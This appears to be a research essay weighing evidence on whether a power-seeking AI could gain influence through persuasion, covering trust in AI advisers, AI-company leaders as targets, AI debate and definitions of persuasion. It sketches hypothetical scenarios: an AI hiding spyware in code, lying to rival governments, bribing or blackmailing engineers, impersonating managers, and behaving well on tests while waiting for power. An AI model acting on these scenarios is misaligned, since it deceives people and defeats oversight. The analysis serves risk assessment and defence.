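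In the last experiment, people ended up choosing the AI's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time, including cases where they had agreed from the start. A record of being right also helped the AI more than it helped the humans. However, the human advisers were ordinary participants who often didn't know the answers. The conversations were short, mistakes had no consequences, and participants were told not to look anything up, whereas a politician making an important decision can ask colleagues and take a week to think.

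People may trust an adviser without changing what they do. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person, and some with nobody. People rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human advisers. Yet the average amount they gave did not differ significantly between the groups. It was £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

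The AI had no instructions to push people in either direction and mostly went along with them, so this doesn't show that it would have failed if it had tried. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers, and it affirmed people's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for humans.

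Such agreeable advice has its own dangers for a head of government. Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?* that AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them "with the authority of objective analysis". A leader misled in this way could start a disastrous war. But an AI that reflects each leader's views isn't steering them towards a goal of its own. To gain power as an adviser, it would have to disagree with leaders when its plan required it, and still be believed.

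### The heads of AI companies

Some writers on AI risk expect the leaders of AI companies to be among the first people an AI seeking power would try to win over. These leaders probably would not have chosen their careers if they had expected AI to turn out badly, and people tend to think well of things they helped create. An AI might only have to convince them that it is safe, which they already hope is true.

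A company leader could also give an AI unusually wide reach. The company's models write software that runs all over the world, so an AI with the leader's support might be able to hide spyware in it. Hundreds of millions of people also talk to the models, and the AI could try to recruit some of them.

All this is speculation, because nobody has tested these people. They also know more about AI's failures than almost anyone, and they employ people to find more. Companies would have good reason to control what their models say about sensitive subjects, such as whether the models can be trusted. Even a completely convinced executive would need engineers to carry out unusual orders, and any of those engineers could object or tell a journalist.

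An AI that says little about its own safety and simply behaves well would be harder to guard against. An untrustworthy AI that was waiting for more power might do excellent work and pass its tests, just as a trustworthy one would. A leader could therefore weigh the evidence sensibly and still reach the wrong conclusion. Better tests would help more than training executives to resist persuasion.

### When rivals have persuasive AI too

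Most contests for power have at least two sides, and each can use AI. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that contests now decided by human reasoning and rhetorical skill could come to depend on who has access to the most powerful AI. If one party's system gains it 2 points of vote share and the other party's system takes back 1.5, the net gain of half a point is about enough to overturn a one-point lead, so even a modest advantage could matter in a close election. If the systems were equally good, their effects would largely cancel out.

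Rival AIs could also expose one another's lies. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 after questioning either one AI adviser or two that argued opposite sides. The single adviser argued for the truth about half the time. People's final judgments were 60% accurate with one adviser and 70% accurate with two. People who started with the right answer abandoned it 51% of the time when a single adviser argued for the wrong one, and 12% to 20% of the time with two opposing advisers, depending on how confident they had been.

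*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar benefit on less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Reading a debate between two AIs raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a single adviser produced no improvement. Still, 58% isn't much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The benefit was also unreliable when weaker AI models judged the debates, so a busy official can't safely leave the judging to one.

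In both studies, the two debaters were copies of the same model. They helped because their instructions gave them opposing goals, so the advice doesn't have to come from two different companies. Using models from different companies also doesn't guarantee that their goals will be opposed. In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) analyse a decision-maker who can consult well-informed but biased experts. A single expert withholds a lot of what they know, and consulting a second expert with a bias in the same direction never helps. Suppose five facts support a proposal and five count against it. Two advisers who favour the proposal may mention the same five supporting facts, while an adviser who opposes it has a reason to mention the other five.

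This makes it dangerous for one AI with its own aims to advise everybody. If the same system advised two governments negotiating a limit on AI development, it could tell each that the other was planning to cheat. Each would then prepare for a broken agreement, and the other would see those preparations as evidence of cheating. Although the governments are rivals, neither would have an adviser with a reason to correct the lie.

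The 2026 post gives reasons to doubt that rival AIs would reliably protect people. An AI might conceal another's lie or have no way to reach the person being deceived. Someone who saw two AIs contradict each other might distrust both, side with the one they preferred, or decide that one had made an ordinary mistake. The post still recommends letting AIs with conflicting goals check one another and report lies to humans. It also recommends against large AI memories shared across a government, which would make it easier for copies of one system to coordinate.

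### What counts as persuasion?

People who disagree about whether AI could gain power by persuasion sometimes mean different things by the word. *Levels of superpersuasion* uses the narrow sense, in which the AI has only words. It quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who is confident that no intelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself, because "Words don't work that way". Caplan is probably right about his example, but it is a very demanding test. An AI could fail it and still persuade an official to delay a safety inspection.

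*My brush with superhuman persuasion* uses "persuasion" in a much wider sense, and concludes that the most effective form is to bribe or blackmail someone and convince them that you mean it. On this definition, the essay considers it trivial that AI will become vastly superhuman at persuasion, because it will be able to find out people's secrets, fears and desires. At least one sceptic of "superpersuasion" gave up their doubts after learning that others counted bribery, blackmail, deception and even drugs as persuasion, but they did not change their mind about how much an AI could achieve by talking.

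Researchers usually distinguish between persuasion, manipulation and deception. El-Sayed and Brown (2024) cite, among other definitions, Burtell and Woodside's definition of AI persuasion as a process that alters users' beliefs. Another study characterizes manipulation by its incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A third defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth.

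Bribery can work without changing anyone's opinion of the request. Suppose an AI offers an engineer $1 million for a password. The engineer thinks handing it over is wrong and does it anyway. They have to believe the AI will pay, but surveys of their views on computer security before and after would show no change. Blackmail is similar, except that the person acts out of fear instead of for money. Campaign experiments measure how people respond to a message they can ignore without consequence, so they don't measure how many people would refuse a large bribe or give in to a threat.

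Deception is closer to ordinary persuasion because it works through what people believe. Some of the evidence on propaganda and AI conversations already includes false claims. But a lie about a policy is very different from a message that seems to come from an employee's manager. The employee may already think they should follow managers' requests, so the AI only has to change their belief about who is asking. The difficulty of changing someone's vote is a poor guide to how often such a trick would succeed, and experiments with scam calls are more relevant.

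Each side can exploit the ambiguity between persuading people and getting their help by other means. A critic might show that advertising barely moves voters and conclude that AI could not get people to help it, which ignores bribes and threats. Someone who fears a takeover might point out that bribes often work and conclude that AI will be able to talk people into anything. The wider claim that an AI could get help by any means short of physical force may well be true, but it is not a claim about social skill. To judge it, we would need to know how an AI could get money or damaging secrets, and how well banks and employers would detect what it did with them.
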